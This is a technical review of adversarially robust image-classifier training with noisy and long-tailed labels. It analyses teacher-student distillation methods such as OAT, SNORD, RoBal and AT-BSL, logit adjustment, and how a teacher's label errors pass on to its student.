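The teacher keeps training alongside the student. In epoch $t$, it uses its current weights to label a lightly altered version of the image, such as a shifted crop, so the student sees slightly different targets each time. Wu and colleagues compare this to averaging several teachers. The updates begin only after the teacher has trained for a set number of epochs, because early labels change too much. OAT has no such waiting period, so its student also receives the unstable early labels.

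Wu and colleagues report that, with labels for only 0.1% of CIFAR-10, 2% of CIFAR-100 and 10% of TinyImageNet (a set of small photographs in 200 classes), SNORD reached 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the fully labelled data. They spread the labelled images evenly over the classes, so the results do not cover imbalance.

The blending rule suits noisy data if its two branches are redefined so that the first takes images with verified labels and the second, which doesn't use the annotator's label, takes the rest. If all the images went into the first branch, every wrong label would keep a weight of $1-\alpha$.

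### OAT's student loss

OAT's main loss for the student is

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_i T_i(x)\,\log S_{N,i}(x')$$

The teacher labels the original image, and the student is trained to match its probabilities on the attacked image. The attack starts from the teacher's top class and uses the same adjusted logits as training. Li and colleagues describe the soft labels as a strong form of label smoothing that adapts to each image, and credit them with reducing robust overfitting. The loss has no blending weight and does not use the annotator's label directly, so nothing in it corrects the teacher's mistakes.

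A second term copies features. Let $F_T$ and $F_S$ be the parts of the teacher and the student that compute features, and let $h$ and $g$ be the two small networks from the teacher's contrastive loss. Then

$$L_{\text{feat}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\cos\big(h(F_T(x)),\;g(h(F_S(x')))\big)$$

This term is the teacher's contrastive loss, except that the student's features replace the teacher's on one side and the attack replaces the strong augmentation. Li and colleagues reason that contrastive training separates the classes well in the teacher's feature space, and that a student with similar features will be more robust. The teacher is an ordinary network, so some of its features may be easy to attack, but the student has to reproduce them from the attacked image, which favours features that survive the attack. A wrong prediction from the teacher can affect this term only by misdirecting the attack.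 The two models' feature sizes must be compatible, which OAT ensures by using a ResNet-18 for both. *ARDIR* (2022) also distils a teacher's internal representation as part of adversarial training.

The remaining connection runs from the student to the teacher. On the images that pass its filter, OAT adds this term to the teacher's loss:

$$L_{\text{push}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big(T_i(x)-S_i(x)\big)^2$$

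Minimising it pushes the teacher's predictions away from the student's, which Li and colleagues want so that the student has something to learn. The student's gradient is zero when the two outputs match, but agreement is harmless when both models are right, and disagreement helps only when the teacher is right.

The push term is too weak to create a lasting disagreement. Consider a filtered image with label $k$. Moving a little probability from another class to $k$ lowers the teacher's cross-entropy at a rate of $1/T_k$, which is at least 1. The push term can oppose this at a rate of at most $4(1-T_k)/C$, which is below 0.4 with ten classes and below 0.04 with a hundred. The cross-entropy therefore always outweighs the push term, and the teacher's best output for the image is still its label with full confidence. The push term does change how fast the teacher learns the label. The teacher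 learns it faster if the student gives it a lower probability than the teacher does, and more slowly if the student gives it a higher one.

This has a small drawback when a wrong label passes the filter. Suppose the label is "cat", the teacher is undecided between dog and cat, and the student gives 0.8 to dog, the correct class, and 0.2 to cat. The push term then strengthens the teacher's pull towards "cat" by about 6%.

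OAT never uses the student's predictions to label or select the teacher's data. It therefore lacks a common reason for keeping two networks different, which is to stop them from reinforcing each other's mistakes when each labels or selects data for the other. The student's predictions affect the teacher only through the push term. Without that term, a practitioner could train the teacher in advance, check its labels and freeze it. Removing the term would probably lose little robust accuracy, since the push and feature terms together added only 0.06 points on clean, balanced CIFAR-10.

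### Soft or hard targets

Several results favour soft targets. Dong and colleagues nearly removed robust overfitting with tuned soft labels, and in Lee and Chung's theory, a student memorises noise when it is given a confident target for an image it cannot learn. However, Gowal and colleagues tried label smoothing on 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, expecting it to offset errors in the pseudo-labels, and concluded that it harmed robustness.

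Label smoothing takes a share $\gamma$ from the hard label and divides it evenly over all $C$ classes:

$$\hat y=(1-\gamma)\,y+\frac{\gamma}{C}\mathbf 1$$

The attack kept the hard label. Robust accuracy was 58.41% without smoothing and between 57.65% and 58.10% for values of $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.2, with no clear trend. Smoothing the labels of the original CIFAR-10 images helped or hurt only slightly.

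The drop is small, at 0.3 to 0.8 points, and stronger smoothing did not do more harm. More importantly, uniform smoothing, unlike a teacher's output, carries no information about the image. At $\gamma=0.2$ with ten classes, the pseudo-label always gets 0.82 and every other class 0.02, whether the pseudo-label is right or wrong. Smoothing therefore can never correct a label, while a teacher's soft label can give a different class the highest probability. There was also less overfitting for smoothing to reduce, because Gowal and colleagues stopped training early and had half a million extra images, whereas the largest benefit in Dong and colleagues' tests appeared at the last checkpoint of training on CIFAR-10 alone.

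Zi and colleagues trained the same student with three kinds of soft label and found that softness by itself explains little. They used CIFAR-10 with correct labels and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Soft labels | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform smoothing | 85.67 | 47.88 | 43.92 |
| Standard teacher | 85.02 | 42.87 | 42.08 |
| Robust teacher | 83.38 | 51.49 | 51.32 |

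The standard teacher did worse than smoothing without a teacher. This counts against OAT, whose teacher is also a standard one, but results from other experiments vary. Compared with each paper's own PGD training on correct labels, a standard teacher's soft labels lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 points in Zi and colleagues' test and by 0.6 in Maroto and colleagues' version of RSLAD, while full OAT raised it by 0.7. Zi and colleagues' standard teacher put nearly all its probability on one class, and RSLAD used that output in both the attack and the target. Maroto and colleagues stopped their teacher early, and OAT keeps its teacher's learning rate high, so both had less certain teachers. The three set-ups differ in too many other ways to prove that the teachers' certainty caused the different results.

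When the teacher corrects labels, the practical alternative to using its soft label is using only its top class. If the teacher accurately gives each of 100 images a 70% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat and 10% something else, then 70 show dogs, 20 show cats and 10 show something else. Hard relabelling labels all 100 "dog" and gets 30 wrong, whereas the soft labels train the student to predict the true proportions. An overconfident teacher loses this advantage because its soft labels are almost hard.

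Wu and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-100 with equally noisy pseudo-labels. Hard pseudo-labels gave the lowest robust accuracy. Soft distillation gave higher robust accuracy but had lower clean accuracy when labels were scarce, and SNORD did better on both measures. The soft-label method also started from an adversarially pretrained network, so part of its advantage may come from the pretraining.

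An attack needs a single class to move away from, and a soft label can point it the wrong way, as the dog example showed. The loss, however, needs the uncertainty in the teacher's soft label. For noisy data, a sensible starting point is therefore to use the teacher's top class in the attack and its soft label in the loss, as in OAT, and to add the given label back only where someone has verified it.

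## Correcting for rare classes

Logit adjustment is the most common way to correct a network's bias toward head classes, and it requires only the count of training images in each class. Wrong labels distort these counts, so a student trained on a teacher's corrected labels also needs corrected counts.

### Why training adds the log counts

Suppose a picture fits two classes equally well, and the training set has 5,000 images of one class and 100 of the other. A network that has learned the training data correctly gives the larger class a probability of 98%, because 50 of every 51 such pictures belong to it. On a test set with equally many images of each class, the correct probability is 50%.

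Bayes' rule separates the picture's appearance from the class sizes. If class $y$ has $n_y$ training images and $P(x\mid y)$ measures how typical image $x$ is of that class, then

$$P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=\frac{n_y\,P(x\mid y)}{\sum_j n_j\,P(x\mid j)},\qquad P_{\text{equal}}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid y)}{\sum_j P(x\mid j)}$$

During training, logit adjustment adds $\log n_y$ to each logit $z_y$, so the network's output becomes

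$$q_y=\frac{e^{z_y+\log n_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+\log n_j}}=\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_j n_j\,e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy drives $q_y$ towards $P_{\text{train}}$. Since the counts supply the class sizes, $e^{z_y}$ must become proportional to $P(x\mid y)$. The same logits without the counts therefore give $P_{\text{equal}}$, so the user drops the counts at test time to avoid favouring head classes again. If some classes will be more common in use, the user can instead add the logarithms of the expected frequencies to the logits.

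This loss is also called balanced softmax. Some versions multiply $\log n_y$ by an adjustable strength. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) tested strengths from 0 to 20 and got the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1, the value that Bayes' rule gives. The strength mattered less on CIFAR-100. The derivation is only approximate in adversarial training, because $x$ is an attacked image and the attacks change as the network changes.

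OAT adjusts the logits inside the attack too, which changes the direction in which the attack pushes an image. Suppose the student's unadjusted output for a tail image is 0.6 for its own class, 0.2 for another tail class and 0.2 for a head class, and the classes have 100, 100 and 5,000 images. Adjustment raises the head class to 0.93, so the attack pushes almost entirely towards it. This threat is realistic, since *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that attacked tail images in long-tailed CIFAR-10 are often misclassified into head classes.

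### The counts must match the labels

The benchmark of Li and colleagues, which adds noise before thinning the classes by given label, shows how far given and true counts can differ. With symmetric noise at rate $\tau$ and $n_i$ images left under label $i$, the expected number of images that truly belong to class $i$ is

$$N_i=\Big(1-\frac{10}{9}\tau\Big)n_i+\frac{\tau}{9}\sum_j n_j$$

At 60% noise and a given ratio of 10, each label covers between 500 and 5,000 images, for a total of about 20,430. The largest class then truly has 1,667 + 1,362 = 3,029 images and the smallest has 167 + 1,362 = 1,529, so the true ratio is about 2. The same calculation for the other combinations gives the following.

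| Given ratio | Noise rate | Largest true class | Smallest true class | True ratio | Given ratio ÷ true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 3,686 | 1,186 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 60% | 3,029 | 1,529 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 40% | 3,535 | 896 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 60% | 2,802 | 1,218 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 40% | 3,400 | 678 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 50 | 60% | 2,600 | 967 | 2.7 | 19 |

The last column shows how much a student overcorrects if it trains on corrected labels but adjusts its logits with the given counts. In the second row, the smallest class gets a fivefold advantage over the largest, so the student would assign a picture to the smallest class even if it were four times as typical of the largest.

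Given counts do suit a student that trains on the given labels. After thinning, the probability that image $x$ carries label $j$ is proportional to

$$n_j\Big[\frac{\tau}{9}+\Big(1-\frac{10}{9}\tau\Big)P_{\text{equal}}(j\mid x)\Big]$$

Logit adjustment removes the factor $n_j$ and leaves the bracket, which is largest for the class with the highest $P_{\text{equal}}$. In theory, balanced softmax with noisy labels and noisy counts therefore still predicts the right class on this benchmark. Misdirected attacks and memorised labels are a likelier cause of earlier methods' failure here than the wrong label distribution, which Li and colleagues partly blame, because the given counts matched the labels those methods used.

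The error reverses if the data were long-tailed before labelling. In the earlier example, noise shrank the ratio from a true value of 50 to about 5 in the given labels, so a student that trains on corrected labels but uses class counts from the given labels would undercorrect by a factor of 10.

### Counts from the teacher

In every epoch, OAT counts the training images by the teacher's top predicted class. If the teacher's labels are right, the counts are too, and OAT doesn't require the noise rate or the transition matrix. Li and colleagues plotted the predicted counts at epochs 10, 50 and 100 for four datasets, including one whose given labels were long-tailed but whose true classes were nearly balanced. They report that the predictions matched the true distribution, but they show this only in charts and don't quantify the error.

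On correctly labelled CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, adding logit adjustment raised the student's clean accuracy from 63.10% to 74.46% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.96% to 31.33%. On balanced data, it lowered robust accuracy from 48.80% to 48.49%, which Li and colleagues attribute to small errors in the counts.

At a given imbalance ratio of 50, OAT's student was more robust with 60% label noise (35.60%) than with correct labels (31.33%). This odd result fits the true-count calculation. Counted by true label, the smallest class has about 967 images in the noisy set and 100 in the correctly labelled one, so a teacher that recovers most of the labels gives the student a much easier dataset.

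A teacher biased towards head classes distorts both the labels and the class counts. Suppose it assigns 40 of a tail class's 100 images to a head class with 5,000. The counts become 60 and 5,040, which raises the imbalance ratio from 50 to 84. Logit adjustment then boosts the tail class more than the true counts justify, which partly makes up for the missing labels. The student will probably still classify the 40 images correctly if they look like the other 60. But if they are all of one kind, such as trucks seen from the front, all the student's training labels for that kind are wrong, and changing the counts used in logit adjustment can't correct them.

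Counting top predictions can also give a tail class a count of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. This can happen if the teacher gives each of the 100 tail images a probability of 0.4 for its true class and 0.6 for the head class. Summing the teacher's probabilities instead gives that class a count of at least 40. The sum also matches the soft labels that OAT's student trains on, as the derivation requires. A practitioner can check either count against the class sizes estimated from a relabelled sample.

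### RoBal and what remains of it

RoBal, the earliest method for long-tailed adversarial training, adds four parts to PGD training: balanced softmax, a cosine classifier, a margin that is larger for head classes, and a TRADES-style term. The cosine classifier scores each class by the angle between its weights and the image's features, ignoring their lengths because the weights of tail classes tend to shrink. Yue and colleagues added the parts one at a time on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and an imbalance ratio of 50.

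| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 54.91 | 28.05 | 26.75 | 21.4 |
| + balanced softmax (AT-BSL) | 70.21 | 31.91 | 29.48 | 21.0 |
| + cosine classifier | 71.99 | 34.73 | 28.43 | 22.4 |
| + TRADES term | 69.31 | 34.87 | 28.64 | 38.9 |
| + margin (full RoBal) | 70.34 | 35.93 | 29.54 | 39.0 |

Balanced softmax alone matches the full RoBal method under AutoAttack in about half the time. RoBal's cosine classifier raises accuracy under PGD by almost 3 points but lowers it under AutoAttack by 1 point. Its normalisation shrinks the gradients that PGD follows, which weakens the attack without making the network more robust. RoBal's PGD scores, including those for rare classes, are therefore too high.

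Yue and colleagues also explain why RoBal had seemed free of robust overfitting. Its code cut the learning rate so sharply after epoch 60 that the rate reached $10^{-26}$ by the end, and the network had practically stopped learning. With the schedule described in the RoBal paper, robustness declined as usual. AT-BSL overfits too, and in a longer run its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 31.78% at the best checkpoint to 26.97% at the last.

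Data augmentation fixes most of this. RandAugment, which applies random combinations of 14 alterations such as rotation and brightness changes, brought AT-BSL's robustness to 34.24% at the best checkpoint and 33.44% at the last. Earlier work on balanced data had found that augmentation alone reduced overfitting without improving the best result. Yue and colleagues attribute the improvement here to the variety of the images. Three of the alterations reduced robustness when used alone, but adding them to the other 11 raised it from 32.12% to 34.24%.

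REAT keeps balanced training but changes the attacks. It weights the classes so that fewer adversarial examples fall into head classes, and it spreads out the features of tail classes. In the same tests it reached 32.20%, close to AT-BSL.

With correct labels, all these methods have the exact class counts, while OAT has to estimate them. The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on correctly labelled CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues produced the first two columns of scores, and Yue and colleagues the last two.

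| Ratio | RoBal | OAT | AT-BSL | AT-BSL with RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.54 | 41.69 | 39.12 | 40.56 |
| 20 | 36.71 | 38.15 | 36.74 | 37.78 |
| 50 | 32.01 | 31.33 | 31.78 | 34.24 |
| 100 | – | – | 28.01 | 30.00 |

OAT leads at ratios of 10 and 20 but not at 50, where it still has the highest clean accuracy, 74.46%. This could happen if the teacher undercounts tail classes, but nobody has measured the errors in its counts. The comparison across papers probably favors OAT, because RoBal scored 2.5 points higher at a ratio of 50 in Li and colleagues' tests than in Yue and colleagues'. On CIFAR-100, OAT beat RoBal by about 2 points at all three ratios. However, the simplest correction with good augmentation does better than OAT on CIFAR-10 when labels are reliable and the imbalance is severe.

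### A teacher trained on a balanced subset

Balanced softmax corrects the student's bias toward head classes but adds no information about rare ones. Cho and colleagues therefore use a robust teacher trained with every class sampled equally often.

1. **Build a balanced set.** Give every class $\gamma$ times as many images as the smallest class has, by repeating images from small classes and dropping images from large ones. They set $\gamma$ to half the imbalance ratio, so each class ends up with half the size of the largest.
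2. **Train the teacher** on this set with PGD training.
3. **Train the student** on the full long-tailed set, with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{BSL}}(S(x'),y)+\alpha\,L_{\text{KD}}(S(x'),T(x))$$

where $L_{\text{BSL}}$ is balanced softmax and $L_{\text{KD}}$ pulls the student's output on the attacked image $x'$ towards the teacher's output on the original $x$. The student thus gets both corrections.

For CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 50, the balanced set has 2,500 images per class. The largest class loses half its images, and each image of the smallest class appears 25 times. Only about 10,800 of the 25,000 images are distinct. The teacher processes roughly half as many images in its 30 epochs as the student does in its 100, so it increases training compute by about half.

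The table shows the results with correct labels, at the best checkpoint except in the last column.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Rarest class, clean | Rarest class, PGD | Rarest class, PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.71 | 27.57 | 12.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| RoBal | 70.54 | 28.83 | 70.4 | 33.1 | 15.9 |
| REAT | 68.34 | 32.45 | 69.5 | 29.1 | 11.6 |
| AT-BSL | 68.43 | 32.27 | 63.2 | 22.0 | 8.7 |
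| Balanced-subset teacher | 70.81 | 34.32 | 73.8 | 36.9 | 36.2 |

On the rarest class, the method beats AT-BSL by 15 points but RoBal by only 3.8. The lead over RoBal is close to sampling error for a class with 1,000 test images, though RoBal's cosine classifier probably inflates its score. The 20.3-point improvement that Cho and colleagues advertise on this class is the gap to RoBal at the last checkpoint. Much of the method's benefit is thus protection from robust overfitting, which is valuable on noisy data because the best checkpoint is hard to identify.

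Overall accuracy was a poor guide to the best teacher. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 10, Cho and colleagues compared four teachers, listed here with their clean accuracy and then their accuracy under PGD.

| Teacher | All classes | Rarest ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 44.27 / 19.67 | 18.4 / 8.0 |
| REAT | 45.73 / 18.22 | 32.2 / 11.4 |
| AT-BSL | 45.38 / 18.04 | 33.1 / 12.4 |
| PGD training on the balanced subset | 35.71 / 14.94 | 34.6 / 14.1 |

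The last teacher performed worst overall but best on rare classes, and it produced the best student, with 46.13% clean accuracy and 22.42% under PGD. On the ten rarest classes, the student reached 38.9% clean accuracy and 17.9% under PGD, well above its teacher. Balance may not fully explain the student's results, because this teacher trained for 30 epochs and the others for 100, and Maroto and colleagues found that stopping a teacher early can itself improve the student. A REAT teacher stopped at epoch 30 would have made a fairer comparison.

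Repeating images from rare classes cannot make up for having so few of them. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 50, the smallest class has ten images, and the student's accuracy under PGD on the ten rarest classes was 5.2%, against 4.2% for AT-BSL. The student's lead over REAT also shrinks with augmentation. At a ratio of 10, the student beat REAT by 2.9 points under AutoAttack without augmentation, and by 0.7 points (20.08% against 19.43%) when both used AutoAugment, a method that applies learned combinations of image alterations.

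Label errors carry over into the balanced set. If half the images with a tail label belong to a head class, as in the earlier two-class example, half of the tail class's 2,500 images in the balanced set are mislabeled, and the teacher trains on each mistake many times. A practitioner with noisy data would have to correct the labels first, either with a standard teacher or, for the smallest classes, by hand. The student's loss needs the same corrected labels, since $L_{\text{BSL}}$ uses $y$ for both its target and its counts.

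### Weighting classes by their loss

Class size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In the tests of Yue and colleagues, cats remained the least robust class, although several other classes had far fewer images. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, therefore identify weak classes by their average loss. Their method starts with ordinary cross-entropy training and then switches to adversarial training with

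$$L=\frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_c L_c+\frac{\beta}{C}\sum_c(L_c-\bar L)^2+\gamma\sum_c\Big(\frac{L_c}{\sum_j L_j}\Big)^2$$

where $L_c$ is the average loss of class $c$, $\bar L$ is the average over the $C$ classes, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The first term counts every class equally whatever its size. The other two penalise differences between classes.

Those penalties can make the student worse on easy classes. The second term's gradient with respect to $L_c$ is $2\beta(L_c-\bar L)/C$, which is negative for an easy class. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, this gradient outweighs the first term's once a class's loss is more than 0.5 below the average, and training then raises that loss. The third term pushes in the same direction.

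A second problem is that a class can have a high loss simply because many of its labels are wrong, and the method would then give the most weight to the worst-labelled class. Logit adjustment with corrected counts avoids this problem.

### Varying the attack by class

RobustLT, from *Taming the Long Tail*, changes how strongly training attacks each class. A stronger attack on tail images forces the network to keep its decision boundary further from them, which counteracts the pull of the head classes. If $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by that of class $y$, and $P(y)$ is the share of images in class $y$, the attack limit is

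$$\epsilon_y=\Bigg(1-\alpha+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_j P(j)\sqrt{\log K_j}}\Bigg)\epsilon$$

The average limit over all images stays at $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50 and the recommended $\alpha=0.3$, the limit is 5.6/255 for the largest class and 12.9/255 for the smallest. Every limit starts at zero and grows over the first 80% of training, so that the attacks change gradually from one epoch to the next.

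RobustLT can run on top of other methods. With a large network (WRN-28-10) on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50, it changed accuracy under AutoAttack as follows.

| Base method | Alone | With RobustLT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 26.15 | 27.49 |
| RoBal | 28.92 | 31.03 |
| REAT | 27.11 | 29.98 |
| TAET | 27.88 | 29.64 |
| AT-BSL with AutoAugment | 34.57 | 37.49 |

Only AT-BSL had the extra augmentation, so its lead over the other base methods is weak evidence about which loss is better. RobustLT helped AT-BSL less on ResNet-18, where it raised accuracy under PGD from 38.38% to 38.86%, than on the large network, where accuracy rose from 37.98% to 42.11%.

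Zhao and colleagues got uneven results when they reran RobustLT. Combined with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images, it raised robust accuracy from 31.50% to 36.69% on ResNet-18 but lowered it from 32.18% to 31.52% on the closely related PreActResNet. They also tested CFA, an older method with nearly the opposite rule, which attacks more robust classes more strongly. With PGD training on ResNet-18, robust accuracy on the rarest eight classes rose from 13.19% to 16.31% with CFA and to 18.60% with RobustLT. Since nearly opposite rules both helped, the two-class theory behind RobustLT is unlikely to be the full explanation.

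The formula has a flaw that matters for mislabelled data. When class sizes fall by a constant factor from one class to the next, the logarithm of the imbalance ratio cancels out, so $\alpha$ largely determines the spread of the limits. On nearly balanced data, the largest class would still train at 5.6/255. OAT's benchmark with 60% noise and a given ratio of 10 is close to that case because its true ratio is 2. Corrected counts would reduce the smallest class's limit from 11.0/255 to 9.2/255 but leave the largest class's unchanged. *Taming the Long Tail* lists known class frequencies among its assumptions. On relabelled data, $\alpha$ should probably shrink along with the estimated ratio.

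### Correcting specific confusions

Zhao and colleagues' method, CGRm, combines logit adjustment and RobustLT's attack limits with feedback from the network's errors. Every ten epochs, it attacks part of the training set, records how often each class's images are misclassified and as what, and gives weak classes more weight. For each class, it also picks up to three wrong classes that its images are often mistaken for, favouring large classes with similar features, and penalises the network unless the correct class outscores them by a set margin.

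Removing one part of the method at a time showed which parts matter. The scores are for a TRADES-based version on ResNet-18, trained with correct labels and a class imbalance ratio of 50, and tested against 20-step PGD.

| Version | Clean | Robust, all classes | Robust, rarest eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 68.29 | 34.92 | 27.06 |
| Without logit adjustment | 56.10 | 32.38 | 20.49 |
| Without class weights | 68.27 | 34.78 | 25.04 |
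| Without the margin penalty | 67.92 | 35.41 | 24.61 |
| Logit adjustment only | 64.60 | 32.96 | 22.31 |

Logit adjustment is the most important part, as it was in RoBal. The margin penalty lowers overall robustness by half a point but raises it by 2.5 points on the rarer classes.

CGRm would need corrected labels to give reliable feedback. If a truck is labelled "automobile" and the network correctly predicts "truck", the method records an automobile misclassified as a truck. Enough such cases would make it penalise the network for classifying trucks correctly.

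Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) train without a teacher in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*. They penalise adversarial examples whose features stray from those typical of their class, and encourage the network to space the classes evenly.

### Comparing the routes

Three groups tested these methods with ResNet-18 on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50. The table's first column of scores comes from Yue and colleagues, the second and third from Cho and colleagues, and the last from Zhao and colleagues.

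| Method | AutoAttack | AutoAttack | Rarest class, PGD | Rarest eight classes, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 25.76 | 27.57 | 1.0 | 13.19 |
| RoBal | 29.54 | 28.83 | 33.1 | 26.71 |
| REAT | 32.20 | 32.45 | 29.1 | 21.91 |
| AT-BSL | 31.78 | 32.27 | 22.0 | 22.75 |
| AT-BSL with RandAugment | 34.24 | – | – | – |
| TAET | – | – | – | 26.12 |
| PGD training with RobustLT | – | – | – | 18.60 |
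| PGD training with CGRm | – | – | – | 27.93 |
| Balanced-subset teacher | – | 34.32 | 36.9 | – |

The two "tail" columns cover different classes. Zhao and colleagues count 80% of the classes as tail, including one with more than 2,000 images, while Cho and colleagues count only the rarest. AT-BSL with RandAugment equals the balanced-subset teacher in overall robustness at the best checkpoint, without needing a second model. The teacher is therefore worth training only if it improves robustness on the rarest classes, and no one has compared the two methods on those classes in CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 with RandAugment, they were nearly level on the rarest ten classes, at 17.2% for the teacher's student and 16.8% for AT-BSL.

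When labels are both noisy and imbalanced, a practitioner can start with strong augmentation and balanced softmax at strength 1, using the teacher's summed probabilities as class counts. A second, balanced teacher is worth training mainly if the rarest classes still lag and have enough verified images to fill its training set.

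## How the teacher's errors and biases reach the student

A student copies its teacher's systematic errors much more closely than its random ones. It can also do worse than the teacher on classes where the teacher is weak, even while the student's average accuracy improves.

| What passes on | Route | Sign to look for | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The student trains towards the teacher's wrong class | The student repeats the teacher's exact mistakes on verified images | Verify labels where the mistakes cluster |
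| Skewed class preferences | The teacher's soft labels favour other classes on images of a weak class | Average accuracy rises while the weakest classes get worse | Set the trust in the teacher class by class |
| Spurious cues | The teacher's probabilities follow a background or colour | Errors rise when the cue is missing or misleading | Vary the cue in training and verify images that lack it |
| Weakness to attack | The student learns the teacher's fragile features | Attacks made against the teacher also fool the student | Attack the student itself at every training step |
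| Hidden traits | Both networks start from the same weights | The student shows a trait that its training images do not explain | Start the two networks from different weights |

Researchers have studied wrong labels and class preferences in adversarially trained students. The evidence on spurious cues and hidden traits comes from ordinary training, as does most of the evidence on inherited weakness to attack.

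### Random and correlated label errors

Uesato and colleagues tested how much wrong pseudo-labels harm a robust student. They used 20,000 CIFAR-10 images to train standard teachers and another 20,000 to train the student. The student always had true labels for 4,000 of its images, and the labels for the other 16,000 contained either random or correlated errors. The random errors came from flipping labels to a wrong class at random, and the correlated errors came from the teachers, which mislabelled between 7% and 48% of the images, depending on how many examples they were trained on.

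| | Random errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates at which robust accuracy stayed roughly level | 1% to 20% | 7% to 23% |
| Highest error rate tested | 50% | 48% |
| Gain at that rate over training without the 16,000 images | 8.0 points | 6.3 points |

Uesato and colleagues measured a gain of 8.0 points with randomly flipped labels and 6.3 points with a real teacher. Their conclusion mistakenly links the 8.0-point gain to a teacher that is wrong nearly half the time.

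Ordinary accuracy was less resilient. In networks trained without attacks, random errors did limited damage, but each additional point of correlated error lowered accuracy by about 0.78 points. Since a fifth of the labels were always true, each additional point of teacher error raised the overall label error rate by only 0.8 points, so the networks reproduced nearly all of their teachers' additional errors.

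Averaging over similar images removes the teacher's random errors but not its systematic ones. If the teacher labels every truck seen from the front as an automobile, those labels are consistent, and the student learns to make the same mistake.

Robust accuracy falls by fewer points than clean accuracy partly because it equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct predictions that survive an attack. Suppose a student has 80% clean accuracy and 60% of its correct predictions survive, which gives 48% robust accuracy. If wrong labels cut clean accuracy to 60% and the surviving share stays the same, robust accuracy falls to 36%. Clean accuracy has fallen by 20 points and robust accuracy by 12, but both have fallen by a quarter.

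### Why CIFAR-100 gives a worse result

One result seems to contradict Uesato and colleagues. In *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*, which introduced SNORD, Wu and colleagues raised the share of wrong pseudo-labels on CIFAR-100 from 30% to about 50%. They report that clean accuracy fell by around 30% and robust accuracy by around 20%, but they don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative losses, which matters for interpreting the result.

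The losses are almost certainly relative. SNORD's best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 23.94% under AutoAttack, so a loss of 20 points would leave less than 4%. Another SNORD test, with labels for 5% of the images, supports this. Replacing the semi-supervised teacher with one trained only on the labelled images lowered the student's clean accuracy from 48.57% to 33.90% and its robust accuracy from 22.78% to 14.47%. Those are relative losses of 30% and 36%, so robust accuracy held up no better than clean accuracy.

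Seen this way, the two papers conflict less. In the main experiment of Uesato and colleagues, training on 4,000 labels alone gave 32.5% robust accuracy. If the same baseline applies to their noise test, the student with 50% random label errors reached about 40.5%. They put this at less than 10 points below the result with cleaner labels, a relative loss of at most a fifth, which is similar to SNORD's 20%. Uesato and colleagues emphasised the gain over leaving the images out, while Wu and colleagues emphasised the loss compared with better labels.

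The experimental designs also differ in ways that favour Uesato and colleagues. Their student's robustness stayed level only up to 23% correlated error, and the CIFAR-100 test began at 30%. They used CIFAR-10, which has fewer similar classes, and a fifth of their student's labels were true, compared with a twentieth in the SNORD test above.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, varied the accuracy and number of pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate small network for each combination, always with 4,000 true labels. More accurate pseudo-labels improved both clean and robust accuracy, with either PGD training or TRADES. Adding pseudo-labeled images helped when the pseudo-labels were accurate and did harm when they were not.

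A practitioner with noisy data should therefore compare the kinds of error as well as the error rates. A teacher that lowers the error rate from 40% to 25% may replace random errors, which a student can partly average out, with correlated errors, which it cannot. If the student copies all the teacher's errors, neither its clean accuracy nor its robust accuracy can exceed 75%.

### How repeated relabelling entrenches errors

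When a teacher trains on labels it assigned itself, its mistakes can become permanent. In self-training, as Zhang, Han and colleagues describe it, a network labels unlabelled images, adds the ones it is confident about to its training set, and repeats. A confidently mislabelled image stays in the set. The network then memorises the wrong label, which can make it more confident in giving that label to similar images and lead it to add them too.

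Repeated relabelling still gave much more accurate pseudo-labels on average than labelling every image once. A simple calculation shows how the labels can improve overall while some classes get worse. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels. Each round corrects a share $a$ of the wrong labels and spoils a share $b$ of the correct ones, so the new error rate is

$$e_{\text{new}}=(1-a)\,e+b\,(1-e)$$

If $a$ and $b$ stay constant, the error rate settles at $b/(a+b)$ regardless of its starting value. Relabelling therefore harms any class whose error rate was already below that.

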